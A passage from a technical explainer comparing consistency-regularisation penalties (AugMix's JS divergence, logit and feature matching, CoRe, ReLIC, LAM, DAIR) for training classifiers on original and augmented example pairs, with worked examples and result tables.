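2. For each weight, draw three operations, such as rotation, translation or posterising (reducing the number of colour levels). Apply only the first, the first two or all three to the original, choosing among these options with equal probability.
3. Multiply each resulting image by its weight and add the three together, pixel by pixel.
4. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1. The augmented partner is m times the original plus (1 − m) times the mixture.
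5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 to make a second partner.
6. Compute the ordinary loss on the original only, and add λ times the JS divergence among all three predictions.

The three-way divergence compares each prediction with their average M:

JS = ⅓ [KL(p_orig ‖ M) + KL(p_aug1 ‖ M) + KL(p_aug2 ‖ M)]

Hendrycks and colleagues interpret the Jensen-Shannon divergence as the average amount of information that a class drawn at random from one of the three predictions gives about which prediction it came from. They note that the divergence cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes. It also cannot exceed log 3, or about 1.10, because there are only three predictions to tell apart. This second limit is tighter for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

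Comparing the original with only one augmented version worked less well, and adding more augmented versions brought only a marginal gain.

The tests used CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which apply 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity to the standard test images. Hendrycks and colleagues removed contrast, colour, brightness and other operations from AugMix because they overlap with these corruptions. They then trained the same network with different parts of the method:

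| Training method | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| Random chains | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| Random chains, with penalty | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixed chains | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Mixed chains, with penalty (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

Removing the penalty from AugMix raises the error by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10-C and 3.9 points on CIFAR-100-C. Most of AugMix's improvement comes from the mixed images, which account for 13.8 of the 15.7 points gained on CIFAR-10-C and 13.5 of the 17.4 on CIFAR-100-C.

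The last two rows differ in which images are used with their labels as well as in the penalty, so comparing them does not completely isolate the penalty's effect. AugMix applies the ordinary loss to clean originals, and the mixed images influence training only through the penalty. The version without the penalty must apply the ordinary loss to the mixed images, since they would otherwise have no effect.

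On ImageNet-C, which applies the same corruptions to ImageNet, AugMix lowered the mean corruption error from 80.6% to 68.4%, while random augmentation with the same operations lowered it to 76.1%. This measure divides the error for each corruption by that of an older network, AlexNet, and averages the results. AugMix also lowered the error on clean images, from 23.9% to 22.4%.

Hendrycks and colleagues also measured stability directly, using short videos in which an image gradually changes, for example by growing brighter. On the CIFAR-10 videos, the predicted class changed between neighbouring frames 4.3% of the time on average with standard training, 2.2% with adversarial training and 1.6% with AugMix. But stable predictions can still be wrong. Adversarial training raised the error on clean images from 5.4% to 17.3%, while AugMix lowered it slightly to 5.1%.

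Later papers reuse the JS penalty in other settings. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) applies it to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and keeps AugMix's penalty weight of λ = 12. *Fed-AugMix* (2024) adds it to federated learning, where several clients train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client computes the penalty on its own images. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) considers AugMix and its penalty, among other training methods, for medical images.

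### Squared distance between logits

Logit matching pushes the partner's logit by 2(z_k − z′_k) and the original's by an equal and opposite amount. The push grows with the gap between the two logits and does not shrink when the model is confident. With logits (10, 0, 0) for the original and (7, 0, 0) for the partner, the push on the partner's first logit is 6, compared with 0.0017 for KL(p ‖ p′).

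The network can reduce this penalty by shrinking all its logits, without improving agreement. Halving them to (5, 0, 0) and (3.5, 0, 0) reduces the squared distance from 9 to 2.25 but leaves the ratio between the two predictions' logits unchanged. The ordinary cross-entropy loss rises only slightly, from 0.0001 to 0.013 on the original and from 0.002 to 0.059 on the partner. Logit matching therefore also discourages high confidence. A developer who sees the penalty fall should check whether all the logits have shrunk.

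Wang and colleagues, who also tried applying their penalties to probabilities and to features, reported substantially worse results for both than for logits.

### CoRe: variance within a group

A dataset may contain more than two versions of the same object, such as ten photographs of one person. *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, 2017) extends logit matching to such cases with a method called CoRe. CoRe groups images that share both a label and an identity, for example photographs of one person wearing glasses.

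The penalty is the average variance of the logits within a group:

(1/m) Σ_j (1/n_j) Σ_i (z_i − μ_j)²

Here m is the number of groups, n_j is the number of images in group j, and μ_j is their mean logit. The inner sum runs over the images in the group. For a group of two, the variance is ¼(z − z′)², so CoRe reduces to logit matching with a quarter of the weight. An image without a partner forms a group of one, which has zero variance, so not every image needs a partner.

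Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove a guarantee for logistic regression when the non-causal factors, which they call style, affect the image linearly. If the model puts any weight on style, a large enough shift in that direction makes its loss arbitrarily large. They show that ordinary training almost surely leaves some weight on style. An infinite penalty forces the model to give the images in each group the same output. Once there are at least as many differences between grouped images as there are style dimensions, these differences span all the style dimensions, so the model can't put weight on any of them. As the dataset grows, the model's loss under arbitrarily strong style shifts approaches the lowest possible value.

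A second theorem covers small shifts and a version of CoRe that penalises the standard deviation of the loss within each group. Let ξ be the largest permitted shift, measured as a squared distance relative to the natural variation in style. To a first approximation, the worst loss under such shifts equals the training loss plus √ξ times the penalty, so the appropriate weight is λ = √ξ. The approximation assumes unlimited data and may fail for larger shifts. Developers rarely know ξ. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest choosing the largest weight that does not considerably raise validation loss.

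Their experiments made a misleading cue predict the label in the training data. One test set kept this link and another reversed it. Each cell gives the error without and with the penalty:

| Task | Misleading cue | Link kept | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man or woman | Glasses | 2.0% → 5.9% | 38.5% → 24.1% |
| Glasses or none | Image quality | 2% → 13% | 65% → 28% |
| Adult or child (stick figures) | Amount of movement | 3% → 4% | 41% → 9% |
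| Horse or elephant | Grey colour | 24% → 30% | 52% → 30% |

The penalty reduced the error whenever the link was reversed, but increased it somewhat when the link was kept. Fifty pairs among 20,000 images were enough for the stick figures. The task with horses and elephants paired 250 elephant photographs with greyscale copies. Elephants are already nearly grey, so the copies barely differ from the originals, but requiring equal logits within each pair still made the network depend much less on colour.

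The image-quality experiment shows how much the choice of group matters. The result in the table comes from grouping different photographs of the same person, which vary in pose and lighting, among other things. When Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen instead paired each photograph with a recompressed copy of itself, only the quality differed, and the error with the link between low quality and glasses reversed fell from 28% to 13%. Adding the same copies to the training set without a penalty made no noticeable difference. Low quality still went with glasses in the copies, so training on them did not discourage the model from using quality to predict glasses.

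The distribution of labels among the groups also matters. In the task of telling men from women, 500 of the 16,982 images were grouped, and half of those showed men. When all the grouped images showed men, the error rose from 24.1% to 35.7% with the link reversed, and to 10.1% with the link kept. On the reversed test set, grouping images by label alone, ignoring identity, did not improve on ordinary training.

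CoRe can also help when the test data isn't deliberately shifted. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen trained glasses detectors on five sets of about 290 photographs, with only ten people in each set. In a sample this small, people with glasses may happen to stand in front of darker backgrounds. The penalty lowered the test error for all five sets, by 2.2 to 6.8 percentage points.

### Counterfactual logit pairing

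*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) applies logit matching to text. Each counterfactual is a copy of a sentence changed to refer to a different identity group, such as another religion. The method aims for a classifier whose output does not depend on which group a sentence mentions. It borrows logit pairing from work on adversarial examples, but penalizes the absolute difference |g(x) − g(x′)|, where g is the single logit of a two-class model. To save computation, training draws one random counterfactual for each sentence.

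The gradient of the absolute difference has the same size whatever the gap between the two logits. If they differ by 0.1, the gradient with respect to each logit has size 1 for the absolute difference and 0.2 for the squared distance. If they differ by 5, the sizes are 1 and 10. The absolute difference therefore penalizes small gaps more strongly and is less sensitive to a few extreme pairs. This helps when some pairs are invalid, since changing the group can sometimes change the correct label. The paper also suggests restricting how the counterfactuals are generated, so that training does not force equal outputs on such pairs.

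### Features that shrink or collapse

Feature matching applies the same squared distance one layer earlier:

Σ_u (f_u(x) − f_u(x′))²

MatchDG uses a penalty of this kind in its second phase. The push on the partner's feature is 2(f_u(x) − f_u(x′)). The penalty doesn't depend on the weights of the last layer, so it has no direct effect on them. A feature that differs by 5 adds 25 to the penalty even if all its weights are zero, so that it has no influence on the prediction. A feature that differs by 0.1 adds only 0.01, but with a weight of 50 it changes a logit by 5.

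Because the penalty does not depend on the last layer, a network can reduce it without changing its predictions. Suppose the features are (3, 1) for the original and (1, 3) for the partner, so the squared distance is 8. If the network divides all its features by 10 and multiplies the last layer's weights by 10, every logit stays the same but the squared distance falls to 0.08. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, discourages this because the squared weights of the last layer grow a hundredfold, but it does not rule out smaller changes of the same kind.

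Cosine distance avoids this problem by comparing only the directions of the two feature vectors:

1 − f(x) · f(x′) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(x′)‖)

For the features above, the cosine distance is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4 both before and after the rescaling, because it ignores length. If the partner's features are exactly twice the original's, the distance is zero, but the partner's logits are twice as large (leaving out the constant terms). Logits of (1, 0, 0) would become (2, 0, 0), which raises the probability of the first class from 0.576 to 0.787. If θ is the angle between the two feature vectors, the gradient with respect to the partner's features f(x′) is perpendicular to f(x′) and has size sin θ / ‖f(x′)‖, so at the same angle, longer feature vectors get smaller gradients.

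Neither distance can prevent collapse, in which the network gives every image the same features. The penalty is then zero, as it is with constant outputs, and only the ordinary loss discourages collapse. Collapse can also be partial. If an augmentation changes the colour that distinguishes two species of bird, the penalty pushes the network to discard colour information, and whether the ordinary loss can preserve it depends on λ.

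To check whether features have merely shrunk, a developer can divide their variance within groups by their variance between groups. Multiplying all the features by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen calculated the ratio for their model's predictions. In the small glasses experiment, a stronger general penalty on the network's weights reduced both variances but did not reduce the ratio. A stronger CoRe penalty did reduce it, which means that predictions for the same person and label became more alike relative to the differences between groups.

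### ReLIC: agreement without class labels

Collapse is a greater danger in self-supervised learning, which trains features on images without class labels, because no classification loss opposes it. Contrastive methods replace that loss with the task of recognising individual images. The network receives an altered copy of one image and must pick out another altered copy of the same image from a set of M candidates. If all the features were identical, it could do no better than chance, and the loss would be log M.

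Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, add a consistency penalty to this task and call the method ReLIC. For image i, the network assigns candidate j a probability proportional to

exp(similarity(x_i, x_j) / τ)

where the similarity compares the features of two altered copies, after a further small network has processed them. The loss has two parts. The contrastive part is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct candidate. The other is a penalty weight times the KL divergence between the probabilities under two different choices of alterations. These probabilities refer to individual images and not to classes.

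Suppose there are three candidates, the first of which is correct, and the probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) under one choice of alterations and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) under another. The contrastive loss is 0.36 in both cases because it depends only on the correct candidate's probability. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.07 because the image is less similar to the second candidate and more similar to the third under the second choice. ReLIC thus penalizes changes in an image's similarities to other images when its style changes.

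Mitrovic and colleagues justify the method with a causal model like the one behind the theorem on causally invariant classifiers, but they assume that the causal factors (content) and the non-causal factors (style) are independent. They show that if a representation supports invariant predictions on a detailed task, it also does so on any coarser version. For example, someone who can recognise dog and cat breeds regardless of background can also tell dogs from cats regardless of background. Recognising individual images is the most detailed task, so invariance on it should carry over to later classification tasks.

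Here too, training covers only some of the possible style changes. Mitrovic and colleagues note that the choice of augmentations implicitly defines which aspects of the data count as style. If the augmentations change colour, then colour counts as style, even when it matters for a later task.

They trained the features on ImageNet, froze them, and then trained a linear classifier on top. The closest comparison without the penalty is SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses the same augmentations. BYOL, another method in the comparison, has no contrastive loss. It uses a squared distance between the features of two altered copies, one of which comes from a target network whose weights are a running average of the main network's. Mitrovic and colleagues noted that BYOL's good performance lacked a theoretical explanation. The tests were ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, which contains other renditions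 of ImageNet's classes:

| Method | Mean corruption error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 76.7% | 63.9% |
| SimCLR | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| ReLIC | 76.4% | 77.4% |
| BYOL | 72.3% | 77.0% |
| ReLIC with target network | 70.8% | 76.2% |

ReLIC did considerably better than SimCLR in both tests but was only one point more accurate on the original ImageNet (70.3% against 69.3%). This suggests the penalty matters more when the data shift. The improvement over BYOL was much smaller, perhaps because BYOL already penalises differences between paired features. On ImageNet-R, the error of supervised training was still more than 12 points lower than that of any of the self-supervised methods. *Pushing the limits of self-supervised ResNets* (2022) built on ReLIC's combination of a contrastive loss and a KL penalty, with the aim of outperforming supervised training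 on ImageNet.

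## Matching only the true class or the loss

Penalties on whole prediction vectors suit pairs that differ only in style. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes several such penalties for semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. GTR penalises the absolute difference between predictions for two randomly restyled versions of an image. WildNet uses the KL divergence for the same purpose, and SHADE uses the JS divergence. Restyling a street scene leaves every car and pedestrian in place, so the two predictions should agree for all classes.

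Copy-and-paste augmentation may keep only the labelled object, and other alterations change the correct label. Penalties on these pairs of original and augmented examples therefore have to compare less of the output.

### What happens to the zebra

In the earlier example, a photograph labelled "giraffe" also shows a distant zebra, and the augmented partner shows the same giraffe without the zebra. Suppose the logits for giraffe, zebra and elephant are (4, 2, 0) for the original and (4, 0, 0) for the partner. The zebra logit is higher for the image that contains a zebra, and the giraffe logit is the same for both, so neither output needs correcting.

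Logit matching still gives a penalty of 4. It pushes the zebra logit down by 4 on the original and up by 4 on the partner, which contains no zebra. The ordinary loss also pushes the zebra logit down on the original, because the label is "giraffe", but only by 0.12. The network can reduce the penalty by ignoring small zebras, which will hurt accuracy on photographs whose only animal is a small zebra.

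*Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* tests this effect on iWildCam-N, an altered version of the wildlife photographs. Each photograph gets a second, smaller animal of a different species that doesn't overlap the labelled one. Targeted augmentation then pastes the labelled animal onto a new background. Matching all probabilities, logits or features gave macro F1 scores 1.9 to 4.3 points lower than augmented training did, while all three penalties restricted to the true class scored at least slightly higher.

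The suppression of other animals cannot be the whole explanation. RandAugment usually keeps both animals in the picture, yet when it produced the augmented examples, one group of penalties still did better than augmented training and the other did worse, although by smaller margins.

### Target probability and target logit matching

The simplest remedy is to compare one number per image. For a pair with label y, the two options are

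target probability matching = [p_y(x) − p_y(x′)]²

target logit matching = [z_y(x) − z_y(x′)]²

Both need to know y, so neither applies directly to unlabelled images. The table compares them with whole-vector penalties on three pairs, with the true class first:

| Penalty | (4, 2, 0) and (4, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) and (2, 3, 0) | (10, 0, 0) and (7, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit matching | 4 | 9 | 9 |
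| KL(p ‖ p′) | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.0015 |
| Target logit matching | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Target probability matching | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.000003 |

Target logit matching correctly gives the first pair, the giraffe, no penalty. Target probability matching gives it a small one because the softmax divides by a sum over all classes. Removing the zebra raises the giraffe's probability from 0.87 to 0.96 even though the giraffe's logit stays the same, so this penalty still pushes the zebra logit on the original down by about 0.02.

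In the second pair, the altered background raises the logit of a wrong class from 0 to 3 and changes the prediction. Target logit matching does not penalize this change. If the objective includes an ordinary loss on the partner, that loss would correct the error.

Pairs from the other class can supply the missing constraint. Suppose grass raises the "sheep" logit but doesn't affect the "goat" logit. Target logit matching then applies no penalty when a goat is moved from rock to grass. But moving a sheep from grass to rock lowers the "sheep" logit, the true-class logit for that pair, so the penalty discourages the use of grass in photographs of sheep. If the network computes the "sheep" logit from the same grass feature in both cases, the correction also applies to photographs of goats. This only works if the developer has pairs for both classes.

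Confident predictions cause the reverse problem. In the third pair, target probability matching barely penalizes a logit difference of 3, just like the KL divergence.

In a two-class task, the two probabilities sum to one, so matching the true class's probability also matches the other. Restricting the penalty to the true class then has no particular advantage, and there is no third class to suppress.

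### Contributions that cancel

Target logit matching can also miss a change within the true class. Take a network with two features, and let both have a weight of 1 towards "goat". The first feature responds to rock and the second to grass:

| | Rock feature | Grass feature | "Goat" logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goat on rock | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Same goat on grass | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Same goat on snow | 0 | 0 | 0 |

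The first two rows form the training pair. Their target logits are equal, so the target logit matching penalty is zero, even though the model has learned two backgrounds and nothing about goats. It therefore has no evidence for the goat class when the goat stands on snow.

Logit Attribution Matching (LAM) compares the contributions that make up the logit instead of their sum. Feature u contributes f_u(x) · w_uy to the logit of class y, where w_uy is the weight between them, and the penalty is

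LAM = Σ_u [f_u(x) w_uy − f_u(x′) w_uy]²

For the goat, the contributions are (2, 0) and (0, 2), so LAM is (2 − 0)² + (0 − 2)² = 8. The network can no longer replace one misleading cue with another without increasing the penalty.

This replacement is sometimes harmless. If the first feature detected a goat facing left and the second a goat facing right, flipping the photograph would produce the same numbers and the same penalty of 8. LAM would then push the network to learn a feature that responds to goats facing either way. That might improve the representation, but the original prediction was already correct for both directions.

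*Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* proves that LAM limits the difference between the two logits. If there are m features, then

LAM ≥ (target logit matching) / m

This follows because the square of a sum of m numbers is at most m times the sum of their squares. The bound is tight when every contribution changes by the same amount, but it is weak for wide networks. With 2,048 features, as in a standard ResNet-50, a LAM value of 0.01 allows the true-class logit to change by up to 4.5. Many small changes in the same direction can therefore change the logit substantially while LAM barely penalises them.

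### Feature matching with the right weights

Each weight appears in both terms of a LAM difference, so it can be taken outside the bracket:

LAM = Σ_u w_uy² [f_u(x) − f_u(x′)]²

This is feature matching with each squared difference multiplied by the square of that feature's weight for the true class. It corrects the mismatch between ordinary feature matching and the prediction. In the earlier example, the feature that changes by 5 but has zero weight now adds nothing to the penalty, and the feature that changes by 0.1 with a weight of 50 adds 25.

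LAM also prevents a model from lowering the penalty by shrinking the features and enlarging the last layer's weights to match, because every contribution f_u(x) · w_uy stays the same. Shrinking the contributions themselves still lowers the penalty, and only the ordinary loss counteracts this.

The penalty acts on two parts of the network. Its push on a weight in the last layer is

−2 w_uy [f_u(x) − f_u(x′)]²

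and its push on the original's value of a feature is

−2 w_uy² [f_u(x) − f_u(x′)]

The penalty acts like weight decay with a different rate for each feature. Suppose a "goat" logit uses an outline feature with values of 3 and 2.9 in the two images, and a greenness feature with values of 0.5 and 2.5. If both weights are 1, the push is −0.02 on the outline weight and −8 on the greenness weight. As the greenness weight shrinks, the model has to use features that stay the same, such as the outline, to reduce the ordinary loss.

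The penalty also pushes each feature's values in the two examples closer together, and it pushes harder on features with large weights. At a weight of 1, it pushes the original's greenness by +4 towards the partner's value. If the weight has fallen to 0.1, the push is only 0.04, whereas ordinary feature matching would still push by 4. The network can then keep detecting greenness for classes that need it, such as tree frogs, without using it for goats.

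*Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* argues that a pair therefore has no effect on the other classes. This is true of the last layer, where LAM changes only the labelled class's weights, but all the classes share the same features. Training on single labels can give a stripes feature a negative weight for "giraffe", since stripes suggest a zebra. Suppose this weight is −0.5, and removing a zebra from a photograph labelled "giraffe" lowers the feature from 2 to 0. LAM then adds a penalty of 1, which pushes the original's stripes feature down with a gradient of 1. The gradient would be 4 with feature matching, so LAM reduces the damage to zebra recognition but doesn't eliminate it.

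In models trained on ImageNet-9, the LAM model's last layer had far fewer large weights than those of models from augmented training or JS matching. This fits the predicted effect, but a penalty multiplied by squared weights would tend to produce smaller weights even if the remaining features were not causal. Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the image regions behind a prediction, provides more direct evidence. In the published examples, the LAM model relied on the foreground object where the model from augmented training often relied on something else. These selected examples cannot show how common the difference is, though LAM also had a higher average OOD score than either of the simpler true-class penalties.

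### Comparing the losses

A covariant pair has two correct labels, y for the original and y′ for the partner, so there is no single true class whose logit or probability should match. The two losses remain comparable, because each measures how well the model predicts the right answer for its own image. Huang and colleagues call their version of this idea data augmented loss invariant regularization, or DAIR. Its penalty is

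[√ℓ(x, y) − √ℓ(x′, y′)]²

which they add, multiplied by λ, to the average of the two ordinary losses. DAIR needs no access to features or logits and works with any architecture. Augmented training already computes both losses, so the extra cost is small.

A simpler choice would be the absolute difference between the losses. The two penalties treat large and small losses differently:

| Losses | Absolute difference | DAIR |
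|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.01 and 1 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 2.5 and 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.017 |
| 0.41 and 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.29 |

By absolute difference, losses of 4 and 1 are about three times as inconsistent as losses of 0.01 and 1. DAIR rates the two cases almost equally. The relation between the penalties, for losses a and b, is

(√a − √b)² = |a − b| · |√a − √b| / (√a + √b)

The last factor lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 0 when the two losses are similar in proportion, and close to 1 when one is much smaller than the other.

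This matters at the start of training, when a classifier with ten classes has a loss of around log 10, or 2.3, on every image. The third row of the table shows a typical pair at this stage, and the difference between its losses is mostly accidental. The fourth row has the same absolute difference, but the model handles one image well and the other much less well. The DAIR penalty is 17 times as large in the fourth row as in the third.

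The derivatives show what a strong early penalty would do. Let a be the lower loss, b the higher one and λ the penalty weight. When a rises by a small amount, the whole objective changes at the rate

- ½ − λ with the absolute difference
- ½ − λ(√(b/a) − 1) with DAIR

If λ is above ½, the first rate is negative however small the gap between the two losses, so the objective improves when the model gets worse on the image it handles better. This pushes a new network towards the useless solution of treating all images alike. With DAIR at λ = 1, the rate is negative only if b is more than 2.25 times a. For losses of 2.5 and 2.1, the rate is +0.41, so training still lowers both losses.

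The protection weakens as λ grows. At λ = 100, a ratio just over 1.01 makes the rate negative. The square root makes DAIR gentler than the absolute difference at the same λ, but some values of λ are still unsafe.

### Different answers with the same loss

With cross-entropy, the loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, so DAIR does not constrain how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes. If the first class is correct, the predictions (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) have a DAIR penalty of zero and a KL divergence of 0.22. This freedom is useful when augmentation has removed a background animal, but it also allows a misleading cue to determine which wrong class ranks second.

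DAIR cannot detect the cancelling background features either. If the other logits do not change, the goat on rock and the goat on grass have the same loss, so the DAIR penalty is zero, while the LAM penalty is 8. DAIR also gives no penalty to a model that is equally wrong on both images, so only the ordinary loss trains it to classify them correctly.

In regression with squared loss, √ℓ is the absolute error. If the correct value is 1, predictions of 1.2 and 0.8 have equal losses and incur no penalty, although they differ by 0.4. Matching the predictions directly would penalise this difference. But for a covariant pair with correct values of 1 and 3, direct matching would also penalise a model that predicted both perfectly.

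Matching losses can hurt the model on the original example when the augmented one is harder. Suppose the augmented example is so blurred that even the best possible model has a loss of 0.7 on it, compared with 0.1 on the original. At λ = 1, the model can lower its total objective by raising the original's loss to 0.31, which reduces the probability of the correct answer from 0.90 to 0.73. Loss matching works best when the two examples are about equally difficult.

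### Sixes and nines

Rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees produces a 9, so the correct label changes. As a classifier approaches certainty in the correct label for each image, the DAIR penalty approaches zero, while the KL divergence between its two predictions grows without limit.

A model trained with KL matching has to compromise. Suppose the penalty averages the KL divergence over both directions, and the model divides all its probability between 6 and 9. The best probability it can give the correct digit, on each of the two images, depends on λ:

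| λ | Probability of the correct digit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.51 |
| Infinite | 0.50 |

At any finite λ, the ideal solution assigns the correct digit a probability above one half, so the penalty alone does not force a classification error. But at λ = 10 the margin is so small that an unusual pen stroke could change the prediction, and at infinite λ the model does no better than chance.

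The same rotation leaves a symmetrical 0 or 8 unchanged, so KL matching is appropriate for those digits. To use KL matching, a developer would have to separate out the digits that keep their labels. DAIR uses the correct label for each image and treats all images the same way.

### Replacing names in a dialogue

The same problem occurs in dialogue state tracking, where a system such as a booking assistant turns a conversation into a record of what the user wants, such as the restaurant's name and the number of guests. If the training conversations mention only a few restaurants, a language model may learn to recall those names instead of copying the one the user gave. Huang and colleagues address this with covariant augmentation, which puts a new named entity into the conversation and changes the record to match.

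Suppose a user asks for a table for two at the Golden Lion, and the augmented version asks for the Blue Door instead. The correct records differ in the restaurant's name but agree on the number of guests. KL matching over the whole record would push the model to give each name a similar probability in both conversations. With an infinite penalty weight, the model could not give both correct names a probability above ½ at the point where the names diverge. The penalty would discourage the model from copying the name from the conversation, which the augmentation was meant to teach.

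The loss for a record is the negative log probability of all its words. If the model has memorised the Golden Lion but not the Blue Door, the losses might be 0.2 and 1.8, giving a DAIR penalty of 0.8. A model that copies whatever name appears in the conversation can have a low loss on both records, which gives a penalty near zero.

The length of the name can interfere with this comparison. If each word adds 0.1 to the loss, a two-word name contributes 0.2 and a five-word name 0.5. The resulting penalty of 0.07 does not reflect reliance on familiar names. Dividing each loss by the number of words would remove this penalty. If the two records can be aligned, a developer could also apply KL matching to the parts that should stay the same, such as the number of guests, and loss matching to the rest.

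### Removing objects from a photograph

Questions about edited photographs mix both kinds of pair. In the earlier example, removing one of two zebras changes the correct count from 2 to 1, while removing a toilet does not turn a room into a kitchen. KL matching suits the question about the kitchen but gives the wrong incentive for the question about zebras:

| Model | Original: probability of "1", "2", other | Edited: probability of "1", "2", other | KL(p ‖ p′) | DAIR |
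|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the edit | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.42 |
| Counts correctly | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 2.46 | 0 |

The model that ignores the edit has almost no KL penalty, and the one that counts correctly has a large one. DAIR instead penalises the model that ignores the edit more. The answer to the kitchen question is "no" both before and after the toilet is removed, so DAIR penalises a model that becomes less sure of "no" after the edit. The same penalty can therefore handle both questions if the developer supplies the correct answer for each edited photograph.

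Huang and colleagues applied DAIR to dialogue state tracking and visual question answering. They report that it consistently outperformed both plain training and augmented training, and that it set new best results on several benchmarks with covariant augmentation. The comparison with augmented training is more informative, because augmented training already includes the new names and edited photographs with their correct labels.

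## How the penalties compare on the same data

The papers that introduced these penalties used different images, networks and training schedules, so their results cannot be used to rank the penalties. Two studies hold those conditions fixed and change only the penalty. The results of the first favour the squared distance between logits, but in the second, the same penalty scores slightly below augmented training on average.

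### Six penalties on digits and small photographs

Wang and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They compared six measures of the difference between paired logits: the sum of absolute differences, the squared distance, cosine similarity, the KL divergence, the Wasserstein metric and a discriminator. Each network faced three kinds of shift:

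- For texture, a filter removes fine detail at four different strengths.
- For rotation, the image turns clockwise by 15, 30, 45 or 60 degrees.
- For contrast, the pixel values shrink to a half or a quarter, or the image becomes a negative, at full, half or quarter strength.

Training used only the original and one extreme version, such as the 60-degree rotation or the full-strength negative, while the tests used every version.

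Accuracy in this study means accuracy on unaltered test images. Worst-case robustness counts an image as correct only if the network classifies all its versions correctly, so it is stricter than average accuracy on altered images. If a network made independent errors on 10% of images at each of five angles, it would classify only 59% of images correctly at all five.

The invariance test is the nearest-neighbour count described earlier, which does not depend on whether the predictions are correct. With five versions of every photograph, an image scores 60% if three of its five nearest neighbours are versions of the same photograph. The lowest possible score is 20%, because each image counts as one of its own neighbours. Wang and colleagues average the scores over images and then over classes.

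A good classifier can have a low invariance score because it can give many photographs of deer nearly the same output. With the discriminator, for example, worst-case accuracy on digits under changes of contrast was 97.7%, while the invariance score was only 20.0%.

These are the worst-case accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with the spread over three training runs:

| Training method | Texture | Rotation | Contrast |
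|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 38.3 ± 0.7 | 15.3 ± 1.1 | 54.5 ± 0.8 |
| Augmented training | 76.5 ± 0.0 | 49.0 ± 0.4 | 77.7 ± 0.8 |
| Absolute differences | 79.1 ± 0.2 | 50.7 ± 2.6 | 83.1 ± 1.3 |
| Squared distance | 79.4 ± 0.1 | 51.1 ± 1.0 | 83.4 ± 1.1 |
| Cosine similarity | 76.8 ± 0.1 | 47.0 ± 0.6 | 80.7 ± 2.4 |
| KL divergence | 75.6 ± 0.1 | 46.6 ± 4.5 | 79.5 ± 2.9 |
| Wasserstein metric | 76.8 ± 0.1 | 49.4 ± 0.9 | 82.8 ± 1.0 |
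| Discriminator | 77.3 ± 0.2 | 47.7 ± 1.7 | 80.8 ± 5.6 |

Augmentation accounts for most of the improvement, raising worst-case accuracy by an average of 31.7 points over the three shifts. The squared-distance penalty adds another 3.6 points on average, and its gain is larger than the variation between runs for every shift. Its lead over the absolute-difference penalty is at most 0.4 points, which is no larger than that variation.

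The other two measures show what the squared distance costs and what else it brings. Each cell gives the figure for augmented training and then the figure with the penalty:

| Shift | Accuracy on unaltered images | Invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | 86.3% → 82.0% | 94.1% → 100% |
| Rotation | 81.1% → 78.1% | 54.6% → 55.2% |
| Contrast | 85.2% → 86.9% | 67.5% → 71.3% |

For texture, the network's accuracy fell by 4.3 points on ordinary photographs and rose by 2.9 in the worst case. Considering all three measures together, Wang and colleagues recommend the squared distance, but they acknowledge that no penalty is best on all of them.

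The methods differ less on the digits. The squared-distance penalty gave the same worst-case accuracy as augmented training for texture (99.0%), and was 1.5 points higher for rotation and 2.0 points higher for contrast. The contrast gain is uncertain because the result for augmented training varied by 2.6 points between runs.

The cosine results need caution because the penalty may have the wrong sign. Wang and colleagues print the formula for cosine similarity, which increases as two outputs become more alike. If the code adds this quantity to the loss unchanged, training pushes apart the outputs for an original example and its augmented version. The invariance scores are consistent with such an error. On rotated digits, the cosine penalty scored 29.1%, compared with 58.3% for augmented training.

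### Fixed and worst-case partners

In the experiments above, each shift had a fixed partner, the extreme version. The alternative is a worst-case partner, the version with the highest loss at each training step. Finding it takes more computation, but the developer does not have to guess which version is the extreme one.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, an earlier version of the same study, tried both kinds of partner with and without the squared-distance penalty. This design separates the two effects that the rotation result of 71.1% in the published version combines. The networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with clockwise rotations only, while the tests also turned images anticlockwise. Averaging the published accuracies by direction gives:

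| Training method | Clockwise, 0 to 60 degrees | Anticlockwise, 15 to 60 degrees | All nine angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 51.4% | 37.9% | 45.4% |
| Fixed partner | 72.2% | 39.4% | 57.6% |
| Fixed partner, with penalty | 80.3% | 49.4% | 66.5% |
| Worst-case partner | 84.6% | 38.2% | 63.9% |
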